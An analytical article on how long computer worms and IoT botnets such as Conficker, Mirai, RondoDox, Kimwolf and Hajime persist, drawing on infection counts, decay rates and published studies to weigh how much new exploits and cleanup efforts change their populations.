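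The researchers also rule out patches, because Microsoft had released all of the relevant ones by early 2009. They overlook the February 2011 update that restricted Autorun on Windows XP and Vista. It came too late to cause most of the peaks, but by weakening one of the worm's routes of infection, it may have sped up the later decline somewhat.

The peak varied by country from 0.01% of broadband subscribers to more than 1%, with a median of 0.1%. Part of the variation came from how many people still used XP or Vista. After allowing for that, Asghari and colleagues could explain 78% of the remaining variation with two national measures. Countries with a high rate of unlicensed software had peaks 5.5 times as high as countries with a low rate, and countries with poorly developed information technology had peaks 2.2 times as high as advanced ones. Each comparison is between countries one standard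 deviation above and below the average. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable the copy. Turning off updates also stops Microsoft's removal tool from reaching them.

However, countries with higher peaks did not tend to have slower declines. Belarus, for example, had a peak well above the median and the fastest decline of all 62 countries.

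### How slowly the worm declined

The median net decay rate was 0.009 a week, so the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. In the countries with the slowest decline, the rate was around 0.005 a week, or 23% a year. In those with the fastest, the number fell by more than half every year.

At the median rate, the infected population halves every 77 weeks (ln 2 divided by 0.009), so doubling the peak adds 77 weeks to the tail, whatever the size of the outbreak. The population takes about 512 weeks, or nearly ten years, to fall to 1% of its peak. At a rate of 0.005 a week, it takes 921 weeks, or almost 18 years. A country with the median rate would need a peak about 40 times as high to have a tail that long.

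These rates are net of new infections, so they don't show how quickly owners cleaned their machines. A decline of 0.9% a week could mean that owners cleaned 1% of the infected machines and new infections replaced a tenth of them, or that owners cleaned 5% and new infections replaced most of them. Reinfection did happen. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings, while others cleaned their computers, which were soon infected again.

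Four researchers at Delft, two of them from the earlier study, tried to separate infection from cleanup in *A Time-dependent SIS-model for Long-term Computer Worm Evolution* (Märtens, Asghari and colleagues, 2016). They took the simple epidemic model, kept the infection rate constant and let the cleanup rate change over time. They described the cleanup rate with a polynomial, a formula whose curve can bend more often as terms are added. On the worldwide data, the model suggested that the cleanup rate started very low, rose sharply and then levelled off.

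The fitted numbers give little reason to trust this separation. Depending on the number of terms in the polynomial, the infection rate came out at 23.5, 12.0 or 7.3 over the whole period, or about 8%, 4% or 3% a week. All three versions follow the data closely, although the one with the fewest terms describes the decline less well. The cleanup rate starts below zero in all three, which is impossible because cleaning machines would then infect them. In the version the researchers preferred, it stays below zero for about the first 37 weeks. Märtens and colleagues warned that different combinations of values often produce similar curves, which makes it "nearly impossible to draw security insights with confidence". The total count alone cannot show how much of Conficker's long life came from continued spreading.

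### Cleanup centres and old computers

Several governments and industry groups set up national centres to help people remove this kind of infection. The German centre, which opened in 2010, identified infected customers and had their internet providers tell them. It also offered removal tools and a telephone helpline. Asghari and colleagues found that such schemes had no visible effect, though they had expected faster declines in the countries that had them, which included Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A test of the difference in decay rates gave a p-value of 0.54, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time.

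One of the two groups had so few countries that the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. The German centre's staff also said that much of the country's work on Conficker came before the centre opened. Still, the result rules out the large, consistent improvement that the schemes' supporters had hoped for.

The centres worked mainly through consumer internet providers, which had most of the infections in nearly all of these countries, so the worm was not surviving mostly on other networks. The providers may have received the data and ignored it because a botnet without an operator seemed harmless. Asghari and colleagues considered ignoring it a mistake, since a machine open to Conficker is open to other malware. Over six weeks in late 2014, 15% of the addresses infected with a newer botnet, GameoverZeus, also appeared in Conficker's logs. Shared and changing addresses distort that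 figure, but the overlap was still 6% when compared day by day.

The Netherlands may be an exception. Between 2010 and 2013, the share of Dutch infections on consumer providers' networks fell from 72% to 37%, while in countries without a scheme it fell only from 81% to 75%. The two largest Dutch providers had been running their own cleanup programmes, which could explain the difference, though the study did not test this.

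In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of XP and Vista, evidently because owners of infected machines were less likely than other people to replace their computers. *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* (Lemos, 2016) reports a similar explanation from Joe Stewart, a member of the original Working Group. He said that many of the remaining machines were old, often with pirated software and updates switched off, and that their owners had no motive to fix them. He expected these machines to stay infected until their hard drives failed.

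Replacing an old computer with one running Windows 7 did not always end the risk, because Conficker could still guess its passwords. Asghari and colleagues treated Windows 7 as immune.

### The variant that could not spread

Variant C offers a rough way to estimate what continued spreading contributed, because machines with C could not infect others, while those with A or B could. Several organisations published separate counts:

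| Date | Addresses with A or B | Addresses with C |
|---|---|---|
| Probably April 2009 | 3.4 million | 1.2 million |
| Early December 2009 | About 6 million | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| April 2010 | About 6.5 million | About 210,000 |

The earliest figures are the Working Group's, as reported by Computerwoche, and those for December are from the Rendon Group. The last row gives Symantec's estimates from The Register's *Conficker zombies celebrate 'activation' anniversary* (2010). The article describes them as numbers of machines, but they are probably based on counts of addresses too. Symantec estimated that C peaked at 1.5 million in April 2009. Its total for A and B may have been a few months old, because Di Mino (2009) of Shadowserver, a group that tracks botnets, had already described Conficker in December as a botnet of 6.5 million machines.

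C shrank by 3% to 4% a week over the year, with little sign of slowing. Over the eight months to December, A and B together grew by about 1.7% a week. If machines with A or B disappeared as fast as those with C, new infections must have added about 5% a week, or roughly 35,000 addresses a day. In May 2009, Symantec separately estimated 50,000 attempted new infections a day. Both numbers are imprecise, but they are close enough to suggest that continued spreading explains most of the difference between the variants.

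The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for the later decline. If owners kept removing or replacing infected machines at 3% a week, while the net decline was only 0.9%, new infections must have replaced about 70% of the losses. Without them, the worm would have fallen to 1% of its peak in about three years instead of nearly ten. This probably overstates the effect of new infections, because the machines left in later years belonged to people who rarely cleaned or replaced them, so the true rate of loss was presumably below 3%. The estimate also does not separate new infections through the added routes from those through the original exploit.

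### What could spoil the comparison

The machines that received C were not a random sample, because a machine had to be switched on and able to reach one of the missed domains while that domain was open in March 2009. Machines that people used daily may have been more likely to receive C, and their owners may also have been quicker to notice a problem. Location is a less likely explanation, because CAIDA found C most active in China, Russia and Brazil, the same three countries that the Working Group named as the worst affected by all variants together.

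The April update is a greater problem because it put a fake antivirus program on machines with C. The program's constant warnings gave owners a reason to act, whereas B gave most owners no visible sign of infection. C may have declined quickly partly because its operators had finally used it. Its defences against removal should have slowed the decline, and there is no way to tell which effect was larger.

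Machines could also move between variants. Variant E may have converted some machines from B to C in April, which would make C's decline look slower than it was. C stopped older variants from running, but once an owner removed C, B could infect the machine again through a weak password. Some of the machines that C lost may therefore have stayed in the botnet as B infections.

The counting method could also have exaggerated C's decline. Machines infected with C used the domains only as a backup, so after the April update some may have stopped contacting the sinkholes and dropped out of the count.

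CAIDA's telescope data avoid this difficulty because C could be identified by the packets it sent in search of other members of its peer-to-peer network. The telescope received 14 million such packets in one hour on 18 March and 7 million in the same hour on 25 April. This decline of about 12% a week is much faster than in the sinkhole data, but the packet count is a poor guide to the number of infected machines here. In laboratory tests, a machine with C tried 1,000 to 2,000 addresses every five minutes at first and only about 200 after two hours. On 18 March many machines had just received C and were probably still in the fast phase. Also, 25 April was a Saturday, when many office computers are off. The telescope data support the claim that C was declining, but not any particular rate.

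Estimates of Conficker C's size differ so much that they can show a decline only if they come from a single series or were made in similar ways. CAIDA recorded nearly 3 million addresses on 17 March. In April, Kaspersky found 200,652 addresses in the peer-to-peer network over 24 hours, according to eWeek's *Conficker infection analysis turns spotlight on number of compromises*. *Hierarchical Models for Indirect Observation in Botnet Population Estimation* (Rhiannon Weaver, 2010) reports 33.6 million addresses over about seven weeks, from sensors covering only 0.15% of the internet's address space.

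In May 2009 researchers told SC Magazine (2009) that the machines trying to infect others had B++ and C. This contradicts the analyses of C's code, probably because of the confusion over the variants' names.

### Infected machines and antivirus detections

When Asghari and colleagues published their study in 2015, nearly a million machines were still infected. In June 2016 Lemos reported a Working Group figure of about 600,000 addresses. If the total was still around 6.5 million at the end of 2010, it fell by an average of 0.8% a week between those dates, close to the median decay in the 2015 study.

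Antivirus companies were publishing much larger numbers. According to CyberScoop (2017), Trend Micro recorded 2,564,618 "successful infections" that year, more than four times the 2016 address count. The worm had not made a comeback. Companies like Trend Micro count what their software finds on customers' computers, and one infected machine can set off alarms on every protected machine it attacks. Sean Sullivan of F-Secure told Lemos that one bad machine on a network of a thousand makes the other 999 "unhappy". A yearly total can also count the same computer many times. But it leaves out infected computers without security software, which are the most likely to keep the worm going.

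Percentages of detections don't measure the worm's population any better. Around the beginning of 2016, Conficker made up 20% of the attacks that the security company Check Point recognised but only 0.6% of the malware that F-Secure detected. The companies had different customers and counted different things, and both percentages depended on how much other malware was around.

Later counts of infected addresses are patchier. Hong Kong's computer emergency team, HKCERT (2019), found 565 addresses in the city infected with Conficker in the first quarter of 2019. Ten years after its last update, Conficker was still the city's third most common botnet, behind Mirai and the 2017 worm WannaCry.

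At a decline of 0.9% a week, the 2016 figure of 600,000 addresses would shrink to about 4,000 by December 2026, and at 0.5% a week to about 39,000. If national decay rates have stayed the same, the true number is probably nearer the higher figure, because the countries where the worm declines slowly make up a growing share of the remaining addresses.

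## Mirai's variants: from a password list to dozens of exploits

Mirai has kept changing since 2016, whereas Conficker changed for five months and then stayed the same for years. Mirai kept changing because its authors published the source code two months after releasing the worm, and other people have modified it ever since, many of them adding routes of infection. Mirai should therefore be a good test of what extra routes add, but most researchers have counted the exploits in its code, and very few have counted infected devices before and after a new exploit.

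### The password list

Mirai infected security cameras, video recorders and home routers that still had their factory passwords. An infected device tried random internet addresses on the ports for Telnet, an old protocol for remote login. When another device answered, the infected device tried ten user name and password combinations, picked at random from a list of 62. If one worked, the infected device sent the address and password to the operators' server, and a separate program called the loader logged in and installed Mirai. The operators used the botnet for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working.

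Unlike Conficker, Mirai could not spread without its operators' servers. Infected devices found other vulnerable devices, but only the operators' loader could infect them. Restarting a device removed the program, so a botnet that had lost its servers would shrink, though another operator could infect the same devices again.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) followed the outbreak until February 2017 with a network telescope of 4.7 million addresses. Mirai's probes were recognisable because they put the target's address in a field that normally holds a random number. Because a device's address can change, the paper estimated the botnet's size from the number of addresses scanning at the start of each hour, rather than from the 55.4 million addresses that sent such probes over seven months.

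Mirai's first scan came from a single server on 1 August 2016. A minute after the worm appeared, 834 devices were scanning. It had infected 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. Early on, the number of infected devices doubled about every 75 minutes, twice as long as Code Red took. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that Mirai spread more slowly because the devices were slow, password guessing often failed, or the loader could not keep up. In September the number of infected devices levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000.

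Mirai's creators were changing it before they published it. Between 7 August and 30 September, 24 different versions reached VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files for malware. The changes included more passwords, a control server with a domain name instead of a fixed address, and code that shut down rival malware on the same device.

### The router exploit of November 2016

The source code appeared on 30 September. On 26 November, a variant began to exploit a flaw in the software that lets internet providers manage their customers' routers remotely. By the end of the month the number of infected devices had reached 600,000, at least twice the September level. Many of the newly infected devices were on European networks where Mirai had hardly appeared before, such as Eircom in Ireland and TalkTalk in Britain.

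The attack had caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, which soon patched its routers through an automatic update system. Antonakakis and colleagues consider this the best explanation for the decline in infections that followed. The decline was not immediate, possibly because the routers had to restart before the patch worked. By 10 December the European networks had fallen back in the ranking, and at the end of February only about 100,000 devices were infected worldwide.

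Mirai fell from 600,000 infections to 100,000 in 13 weeks, a net decline of about 14% a week, compared with a median of 0.9% for Conficker. Patched routers account for much of the decline, but the older infections were disappearing too. Between 21 September and the end of February, the three providers with the largest declines lost about 69,500 infected devices, 30% of the losses on all networks. At one of them, Telefónica Colombia, 98.5% of the infections disappeared. Antonakakis and colleagues took this as a sign that some providers had intervened. Owners acting individually are unlikely to have produced such a drop.

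The router exploit therefore doubled Mirai's population but did little to extend its lifespan. Like Nimda's email route, it gave the worm a new pool of machines to infect, but providers could patch many of them remotely, and the pool shrank within weeks. Nobody could remotely patch the cameras and recorders with factory passwords, so Mirai could keep reinfecting them wherever providers did not step in.

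### Rival versions

After the source code was released, many people ran their own Mirai botnets. Antonakakis and colleagues sorted the control servers into 33 groups that shared no infrastructure, and in about four months they found 48 new password lists. But apart from the spike in November, the total number of infected devices did not grow. The operators seem to have competed largely for the same devices, since Mirai closes the login ports of a device it enters and stops other malware on it.

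The researchers compared the rival groups by counting how often customers of a large American internet provider looked up each group's domain names. The highest daily count, 61,440, belonged to a group whose program showed no development over time. This group carried out the October 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, which disrupted access to Twitter, Netflix and many other sites. A group that added the router exploit, and for a while a domain generation algorithm like Conficker's, had a peak of 36,378. Another group kept adding passwords but ranked 19th of the 33.

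The number of lookups is a rough measure of a botnet's size, because they all came from one American provider, while 41.5% of the infected devices in September were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam. The router exploit worked mainly in Europe, so the count probably underestimates the botnet of the group that used it. Still, the comparison gives no evidence that the operators who changed Mirai most frequently also infected the most devices.

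### Sixty-three exploits by 2020

In *No Spring Chicken*, Al Alsadi, Sameshima and colleagues (2022) traced how the exploits multiplied, using 17,720 malware samples from 2015 to 2020 that targeted household and similar devices. They collected the samples from a honeypot (a system that poses as a vulnerable device to attract attacks), a public list of addresses that distribute malware, and an older research collection. About 2,800 of the samples were scripts and text files, and only one of these contained exploits.

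The researchers ran the newer programs in a closed test network and recorded the attacks they attempted. They sorted the programs into 156 groups of similar files and took apart one program from each group by hand. They then made a signature for every exploit they found and searched the older samples for it.

All the samples from 2015 and 2016 relied on passwords alone. The collection must have missed some important variants, because the router exploit had infected hundreds of thousands of devices by the end of November 2016. The samples from 2017 contained 10 different exploits, those from 2018 contained 15, those from 2019 contained 26 and those from 2020 contained 58. In total there were 63 different exploits, aimed at 68 flaws. No sample from 2018 had more than nine exploits, while one Mirai sample from late 2020 had 35. Most samples still had only one or two. Exploits for 64 of the 68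 flaws appeared in Mirai before they appeared in any other family.

On average, the first sample to exploit one of these flaws appeared 29 months after the flaw was published. Attackers who target desktop and server software usually hurry to use a flaw before owners install the patch. Al Alsadi and colleagues concluded that owners of routers and cameras rarely install patches, so an attacker has little reason to hurry. One exploit worked against both a flaw from 2009 and another published ten years later.

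The paper reports an average of 23 months between an exploit's first and last appearance. It identifies only five exploits that disappeared after a short period. Most of the others were still in the newest samples, so their full lifespans must be longer than those measured.

However, the paper contradicts itself on both points. Its discussion says that attackers abandoned about half of the exploits early, and its conclusion gives an average of 38 months. The yearly counts support the figure of five, because 58 of the 63 exploits appear in samples from 2020, but the counts are hard to reconcile with either average. If attackers dropped only five exploits, at least half of the 63 must have first appeared in 2020. The collection ended that October, so the average up to then could not have exceeded about 19 months. The finding that attackers rarely removed an exploit from their code is therefore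 more reliable than any of the averages.

### What an exploit in a sample shows

*The Circle Of Life* (Alrawi, Lever and colleagues, 2021) describes similar growth and covers a larger collection, 166,772 samples uploaded to VirusTotal in 2019. It also includes a timeline, compiled from other security researchers' reports, of 70 exploits used in Mirai variants since the source code was released. The number rose sharply in 2019, when malware authors began to target office network equipment, storage devices and industrial controllers. In the samples, the most common exploit targeted a Huawei router and appeared in about 25,000 files, while many others appeared in only about 200 each.

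These figures count files, not infected devices. An author who compiles the same source code for six types of processor produces six files. Authors also copy exploits from each other in bundles. Six of the exploits that Alrawi and colleagues list appear in exactly 209 samples each, with the same split between processor types. They target products as different as a television receiver, a building controller and Oracle's server software, so they were very probably copied as a set. Someone could copy that set without knowing whether any of the exploits worked.

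The exploits rank differently when counted by attacks instead of by malware files. In June 2019, honeypots run by the security company Bad Packets received about 400,000 scans from malware of this kind, and 55% of them targeted a single flaw in camera software. Among the scans for routers, the most common exploit was one for Linksys models, not the Huawei exploit. The rankings can differ because a few operators may send most of the scans while hundreds of others produce most of the files.

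Attempted attacks do not always infect devices. An exploit adds many devices to a botnet only if it works and many vulnerable devices are reachable from the internet and free of rival malware. Al Alsadi and colleagues assume that attackers keep an exploit if it brings in enough devices. That is plausible for the most common exploits. But leaving an old exploit in the code takes a malware developer almost no effort, so its continued presence is weak evidence that it still infects anything.

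### Botnets that last for days

The exploits stayed in use for months or years, but the individual botnets were short-lived. *Disposable Botnets* (Tanabe, Watanabe and colleagues, 2022) describes how long malware samples and servers remained in use, based on 64,260 samples collected in three periods between October 2016 and January 2021. It focuses on Mirai and two similar families, Bashlite and Tsunami. In the first two periods, about 80% of the samples analysed in detail appeared for less than three days. About 70% of the servers that distributed or controlled the malware were active for five days or less. In 2020, about 90% of the control servers lasted less than five days.

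Most samples had the address of just one control server built in. Only 6% of those that called a server tried more than one, and about 10% used a domain name. To find out what happened when a server disappeared, the researchers let 50 samples run for up to a week. Most lost contact within a day or two, and the longest connection lasted 142 hours. Each of the 50 then kept trying to reach its original server. The researchers watched for another 24 hours and saw no operator move any sample to a new server.

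Three of the 50 samples used a domain name, which would normally let an operator point infected devices to a different server, but these samples looked up the name only once, when they started. The operators also sent no new versions of the program while the connections lasted, so a device got a new exploit only when someone infected it again with a newer version.

Fifty samples are too few to show that no operator could do better. The same researchers also found groups of closely related samples whose developers kept changing the control server and adding functions. A short-lived sample does not always mean a short-lived operation. The server's address is part of the program, so an operator who changes servers has to build a new file. If an operator did this every week, a single operation would look like a series of unrelated botnets. Tanabe and colleagues suspect that some operators did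 this, using cloud companies that let customers change internet addresses at little or no cost, which would have helped them evade lists of blocked addresses.

Either way, the operator lost the use of the infected devices until someone infected them again. This was a modest setback, because the first Mirai botnet had infected 64,500 devices in 20 hours. Tanabe and colleagues describe a cycle in which operators infect devices, use them briefly for attacks and abandon them, and other operators soon find them again. The vulnerable devices and the published source code outlast each botnet, so the code family can survive for a decade even though most of its botnets disappear within days. Hajime and Mozi depend much less on servers because their infected devices pass the program to each other.

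Some malware authors also tried to make each infection last longer. Alrawi and colleagues found samples from 2019 that set themselves to run again after a device restarted. Other samples switched off a safety mechanism that restarts a device when its software fails. If these methods work, they lower the cleanup rate, which can lengthen an infection as much as a new exploit can. Tanabe and colleagues restarted their test devices after each run to check for traces, and describe the three families they studied as non-persistent.

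### RondoDox: 174 flaws in nine months

By 2025 some operators were rotating exploits quickly instead of accumulating them. RondoDox, a botnet that appeared that spring, started with two flaws and soon used 56, in products from more than 30 manufacturers, according to iTnews' *RondoDox IoT botnet swells to 56 exploits in shotgun campaign*. SecurityWeek, citing the same research by the security company Trend Micro, adds that 18 of these flaws had no number in the standard public catalogue.

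The most detailed record comes from honeypots at another security company, Bitsight. In *RondoDox Botnet*, Godinho counted attacks on 174 flaws between 25 May 2025 and 16 February 2026. The operators used 84 of the flaws on only one day. The average across all 174 was 18 days, so the other 90 stayed in use for about 34 days on average.

The number of flaws the operators used in a single day rose to 49 on 19 October and then settled at around 40. In early January 2026 it fell to two. Both are in server software, so the operators had largely stopped targeting household devices. One of them, React2Shell, became public on 3 December 2025, and the operators were using it three days later.

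They usually took longer. Godinho gives dates for 11 flaws from 2025, and the median delay between publication and first use was 115 days. Al Alsadi and colleagues had found an average of 129 days for flaws published between September 2018 and August 2020. The comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that operators had become much quicker at exploiting new flaws.

Exploits lasted an average of 18 days in RondoDox, compared with months or years in *No Spring Chicken*. Much of the difference comes from where the exploits are stored. A Mirai variant carries them in its program, so anyone who copies the code also copies the old exploits. The RondoDox program carries none and cannot spread by itself. Its operators' servers scan the internet and send the exploits, so the operators can add or drop one within a day without changing the infected devices. The two studies also measured different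 things, since an exploit can stay in a program's code long after anyone last used it successfully.

RondoDox is therefore not a worm in the strict sense, although it resembles Mirai so closely that security software often labels it a variant. Its size also follows a simpler rule than a worm's. Suppose that the operators' servers infect c devices a day and that a share γ of the infected devices drops out each day. The population then settles at

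c/γ

A botnet that gained 1,000 devices a day and lost 20% of its population a day would level off at 5,000 devices. An exploit that brought in another 100 a day would raise that to 5,500. But if the operators' servers stopped, nothing would replace the losses, and the population would halve every three and a half days however many exploits the malware had.

It is unknown how much the exploits enlarged RondoDox. Honeypots recorded up to 15,000 attempts a day, but they do not record successes elsewhere. Some of the exploits probably never worked. The operators built the first one so badly that they stopped after 12 minutes and did not resume for ten days. At least one later exploit contained a mistake that made it useless against the product it targeted. Godinho thinks the operators tried many flaws and kept those that brought results. The large number of trials that lasted one day fits this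 explanation, but the operators may also have discarded usable flaws because they had built the exploits incorrectly.

Godinho also examined a claim that a second version of RondoDox had a peer-to-peer network, which would have made it much harder to shut down. The addresses offered as evidence had only hosted files for download, and the four control servers that Godinho found were all central ones.

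### Aisuru, Kimwolf and the police

A single new route can matter more than a long list of exploits if it reaches devices that rivals cannot. Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai, emerged in late 2024. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a news site on computer crime, someone used Aisuru in October 2025 to start a variant called Kimwolf, which could infect devices behind home routers. CyberScoop reports that Kimwolf's operators did this through residential proxy networks, which sell customers a path onto the internet through other people's home connections. The operators had found a way to use that path to reach devices inside the home. Kimwolf grew very quickly. On 2 January 2026 the security company Synthient made the weakness public, which slowed the spread somewhat.

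On 19 March, American authorities seized domains and servers belonging to the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the people running them. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) says the four had infected more than three million devices by that month. DW reports that Aisuru and Kimwolf had millions of devices each, which would put the total well above three million.

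The department's figure may include devices that were no longer infected in March, and its announcement came on the day of the operation, too early to count the devices still infected. No comparable later count is known, so the operation's effect on the number of infected devices is uncertain. Indirect evidence, including Censys's finding that Aisuru's reported control servers recovered quickly, suggests that the interruption was short. CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reported in June that the operation had not reduced the level of attacks in Russia. This assessment came from StormWall, which sells protection against such attacks. Other botnets could also have kept the number of attacks high even if Aisuru and Kimwolf had shrunk.

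Kimwolf also survived an arrest. In May, Canadian authorities arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and operating it, KrebsOnSecurity reported. A seventh version had been running since February, before the seizure. *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) describes how this version keeps its list of server addresses on Ethereum, a blockchain. Many independent computers hold copies of a blockchain, so police cannot remove an entry by seizing one server. If infected devices check the list again after losing contact, the operators can direct them to a new server, which the operators of the disposable botnets apparently could not do.

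Seizing servers takes control away from an operator but leaves the devices as easy to infect as before. Mirai's largest measured declines came in the winter of 2016 to 2017, when Deutsche Telekom patched its routers and other providers apparently acted against infections on their own networks. Synthient's disclosure also addressed a route of infection, but less successfully.

A seizure can also leave the source code in circulation. A court-authorised operation targeted Moobot, another Mirai variant, in 2024. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) reports that, two years later, Censys found an exposed server that held Moobot's source code and records of current attacks.

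New botnets with long lists of exploits continue to appear. In October 2026, *Hackers Exploit 24 IoT Vulnerabilities to Install ClingSTUN Linux Backdoor* (Waqas, 2026) described malware that attackers install through 24 flaws, though it has no established link to Mirai. Evooo1Bot, active since July, turns infected devices into proxies that pass on other people's traffic, according to *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026). The security company Fortinet classes it as a new family, but its developers took the code for denial-of-service attacks from Mirai and added password guessing and a set of exploits.

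ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026), a Japanese version of Fortinet's analysis, lists ten flaws that Evooo1Bot's operators have used, with catalogue numbers dated from 2007 to 2025. Al Alsadi and colleagues also found two of the ten in samples up to 2020. One of the two, a flaw in Netgear routers, dates from 2016, the year Mirai first appeared.

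## Hajime: how new exploits changed the size of a botnet

Hajime provides the clearest available evidence of how new exploits change a botnet's size, because researchers were already counting its infected devices when it began using them. The worm appeared in October 2016, shortly after Mirai, and at first spread through the same kind of factory passwords. Its infected devices accept only files signed with one private key, so a single operator probably controls them all. No one has reported an attack by Hajime on a website or network, and its operator claims in messages that the aim is to secure the devices.

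### How updates spread

Hajime consists of a core program, which communicates with other infected devices, and an attack program, which scans random addresses and tries to infect them. Each program has five versions for different types of processor, and the exploits differ between versions. An infected router with one kind of MIPS processor may therefore try an exploit that an infected camera with an ARM processor never uses.

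The devices find each other through the public directory of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Every day, each device calculates an identifier from the date and the name of Hajime's configuration file, then looks up that identifier to find other devices that have the file. Conficker's machines calculated their daily domain names in a similar way, but nobody has to register a BitTorrent identifier, so no registry can block it.

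At midnight GMT the device downloads the configuration file from another infected device. The file lists the current version of both programs for each processor type. If a newer version exists, the device finds it in the same way, checks the signature and runs it.

New versions of the core program reached nearly every device soon after midnight. Attack programs seemed to spread less completely, because many devices kept offering or requesting old versions until the next core update. Some of these may have been leftover directory entries rather than devices still running old code. The operator could still reach most of the botnet within a day. In March 2009, by contrast, only about a third of Conficker's machines received a new variant through the domains that defenders had missed.

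### Counting keys instead of addresses

The main measurements come from *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, for which Herwig, Harvey and colleagues tracked the worm from 26 January to 31 May 2018. They calculated the daily identifiers and asked the directory every 16 minutes which devices were offering Hajime's files. They also pretended to offer the files and recorded the devices that requested them.

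The researchers then contacted each device and obtained its public key, which the core program generates when it starts. They counted the different keys in each 20-minute interval, which avoids most of the errors of counting addresses. In mid-March, each infected Chinese address had an average of 3.7 keys, while each Brazilian key appeared at an average of 1.3 addresses. The count still missed devices that did not answer, and it could include a device twice if the device restarted during an interval.

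Earlier estimates are not comparable with the 2018 counts. Securelist's *Hajime, the mysterious evolving botnet* reported 297,499 infected hosts in spring 2017 based on devices requesting the configuration file, but only 15,888 based on devices offering it. Both were totals over a period, not the number infected at one time. Radware's *Hajime Botnet Makes a Comeback With Massive Scan for MikroTik Routers* (2018) nevertheless gave the botnet's 2017 size as over 300,000. Comparing that figure with the 2018 counts would suggest a collapse that may never have happened.

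### The jumps of March and May 2018

Until late March, Hajime had about 40,000 infected devices at any time. At 15:10 GMT on 24 March, the operator released an attack program with an exploit for routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik. Only the version for one type of MIPS processor contained the exploit. *Quick summary about the Port 8291 scan* (2018), by 360 Netlab, a research team at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, dates the resulting wave of scans to around 16:00 GMT. Most devices had to wait until midnight for the update, but some have wrong clocks and fetch updates early.

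| Time (GMT) | Infected devices per 20-minute interval |
|---|---|
| Last hour of 24 March | 42,674 |
| First hour of 25 March | 71,026 |
| Start of 26 March | 93,467 |
| 31 hours after the GPON exploit of 8 May | 95,746 |
| Average for 31 May | 42,042 |

The number of infected devices more than doubled in about a day. It then dropped slightly, fluctuated much more than before, and generally declined in late April.

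The second peak came after the operator added an exploit for GPON home routers, which connect homes to fibre-optic lines, on 8 May, ten days after the flaws became public. How much the botnet grew as a result is uncertain, because a fault in the researchers' data collection made the counts too low from 30 April to 6 May, just before the release. By the end of May the botnet had returned to its size before either exploit, so the second rise lasted about three weeks at most.

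Herwig and colleagues describe a third doubling, in January 2017, but their figures do not show that the botnet itself doubled in size. The figures come from attacks using a router exploit that Mirai had begun to use in late November 2016 and Hajime about a month later. When such an attack failed, some routers mistook part of it for a domain name and tried to look it up. A sample of those lookups contained about 2,300 attacking addresses per 20-minute interval in the two hours before an update on 11 January and 4,000 in the two hours after. The sample could include only devices that were using this exploit, so a device that Hajime had already infected would first appear in it after receiving the update.

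### Which devices and countries changed

Of the Hajime devices that Censys could identify, 0.79% were MikroTik products the day before the exploit and 80.29% were the day after. Censys had no information about more than 80% of the addresses, according to the slides for the researchers' conference talk, *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime*. MikroTik's share of the whole botnet on 25 March was probably well below 80%, because the botnet had only about doubled and most of the earlier infections were on other products.

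The exploit affected some countries far more than others. Russia had about 500 infected devices before the release, 3,699 within five hours and 5,963 in the first hour of the next day. South Korea, Turkey and Mexico hardly changed. After the GPON exploit, Mexico had most of the new infections, and its infected devices went from almost all ARM to mostly MIPS.

Two ten-day periods without updates to the core program show how much of the first change lasted. The first ended six days before the MikroTik exploit, and the second began three weeks after it:

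| Country | Keys, 8–18 March | Keys, 14–24 April |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 765,729 | 651,236 |
| Iran | 26,142 | 102,455 |
| India | 3,722 | 67,560 |
| Indonesia | 3,688 | 41,128 |
| Russia | 9,170 | 27,033 |
| South Korea | 39,368 | 29,237 |
| Mexico | 20,621 | 12,840 |

In the ten countries with the most infections over the whole study, the number of keys rose by only about 5%, because Brazil's decline offset much of the growth elsewhere. Counting keys gives extra weight to devices that restarted often. The counts still show that the exploit changed where Hajime's infections were located for at least several weeks, even though the total number changed little.

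### Short infections in a stable botnet

Half of the keys lasted less than about five hours, yet the total stayed near 40,000 for two months because new infections replaced the ones that ended. As with RondoDox, the size of a steady botnet equals the number of new infections per hour multiplied by their average duration in hours.

Herwig and colleagues recorded about 2,000 arrivals and departures every 20 minutes. For a botnet of 40,000 devices, this implies an average stay of nearly seven hours. The full count of 10.5 million keys in 126 days implies only about 1,160 new keys every 20 minutes, or an average stay of more than 11 hours. By either estimate, the botnet replaced the equivalent of all its infections at least about twice a day.

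Many of the "new" infections were probably reinfections of the same devices. A restart removes Hajime from most devices, but other infected devices soon find and reinfect them, and each then receives a new key. Frequent restarts also make the median key lifetime misleadingly short. Suppose 50 devices stay infected continuously for ten days and another 50 restart every five hours. The first group produces 50 keys and the second 2,400, so 98% of the keys last five hours even though half the devices never lost the infection.

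Some of the short key lifetimes may have causes other than restarts, such as unreliable connections. An earlier study found that home routers restart about once a day in developing countries and once a month in developed ones, but keys in the United States did not last as long as those in Brazil or India.

The median lifetime of a key rose from 5.6 hours in the March period to 6.9 hours in the April period, and the share of keys that lasted more than a day rose from 18.3% to 23.7%. On 26 March the operator had released a core program that could start again after a reboot, but this is unlikely to explain the longer lifetimes, since a device generates a new key each time it restarts. The newly infected routers probably restarted less often than the devices infected earlier.

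### Why the total fell back

Hajime found vulnerable devices so quickly that its size depended mainly on the number of those devices. A new exploit gave it more devices to infect, and it infected them within a day or two. If the number of vulnerable devices then fell, the botnet shrank too.

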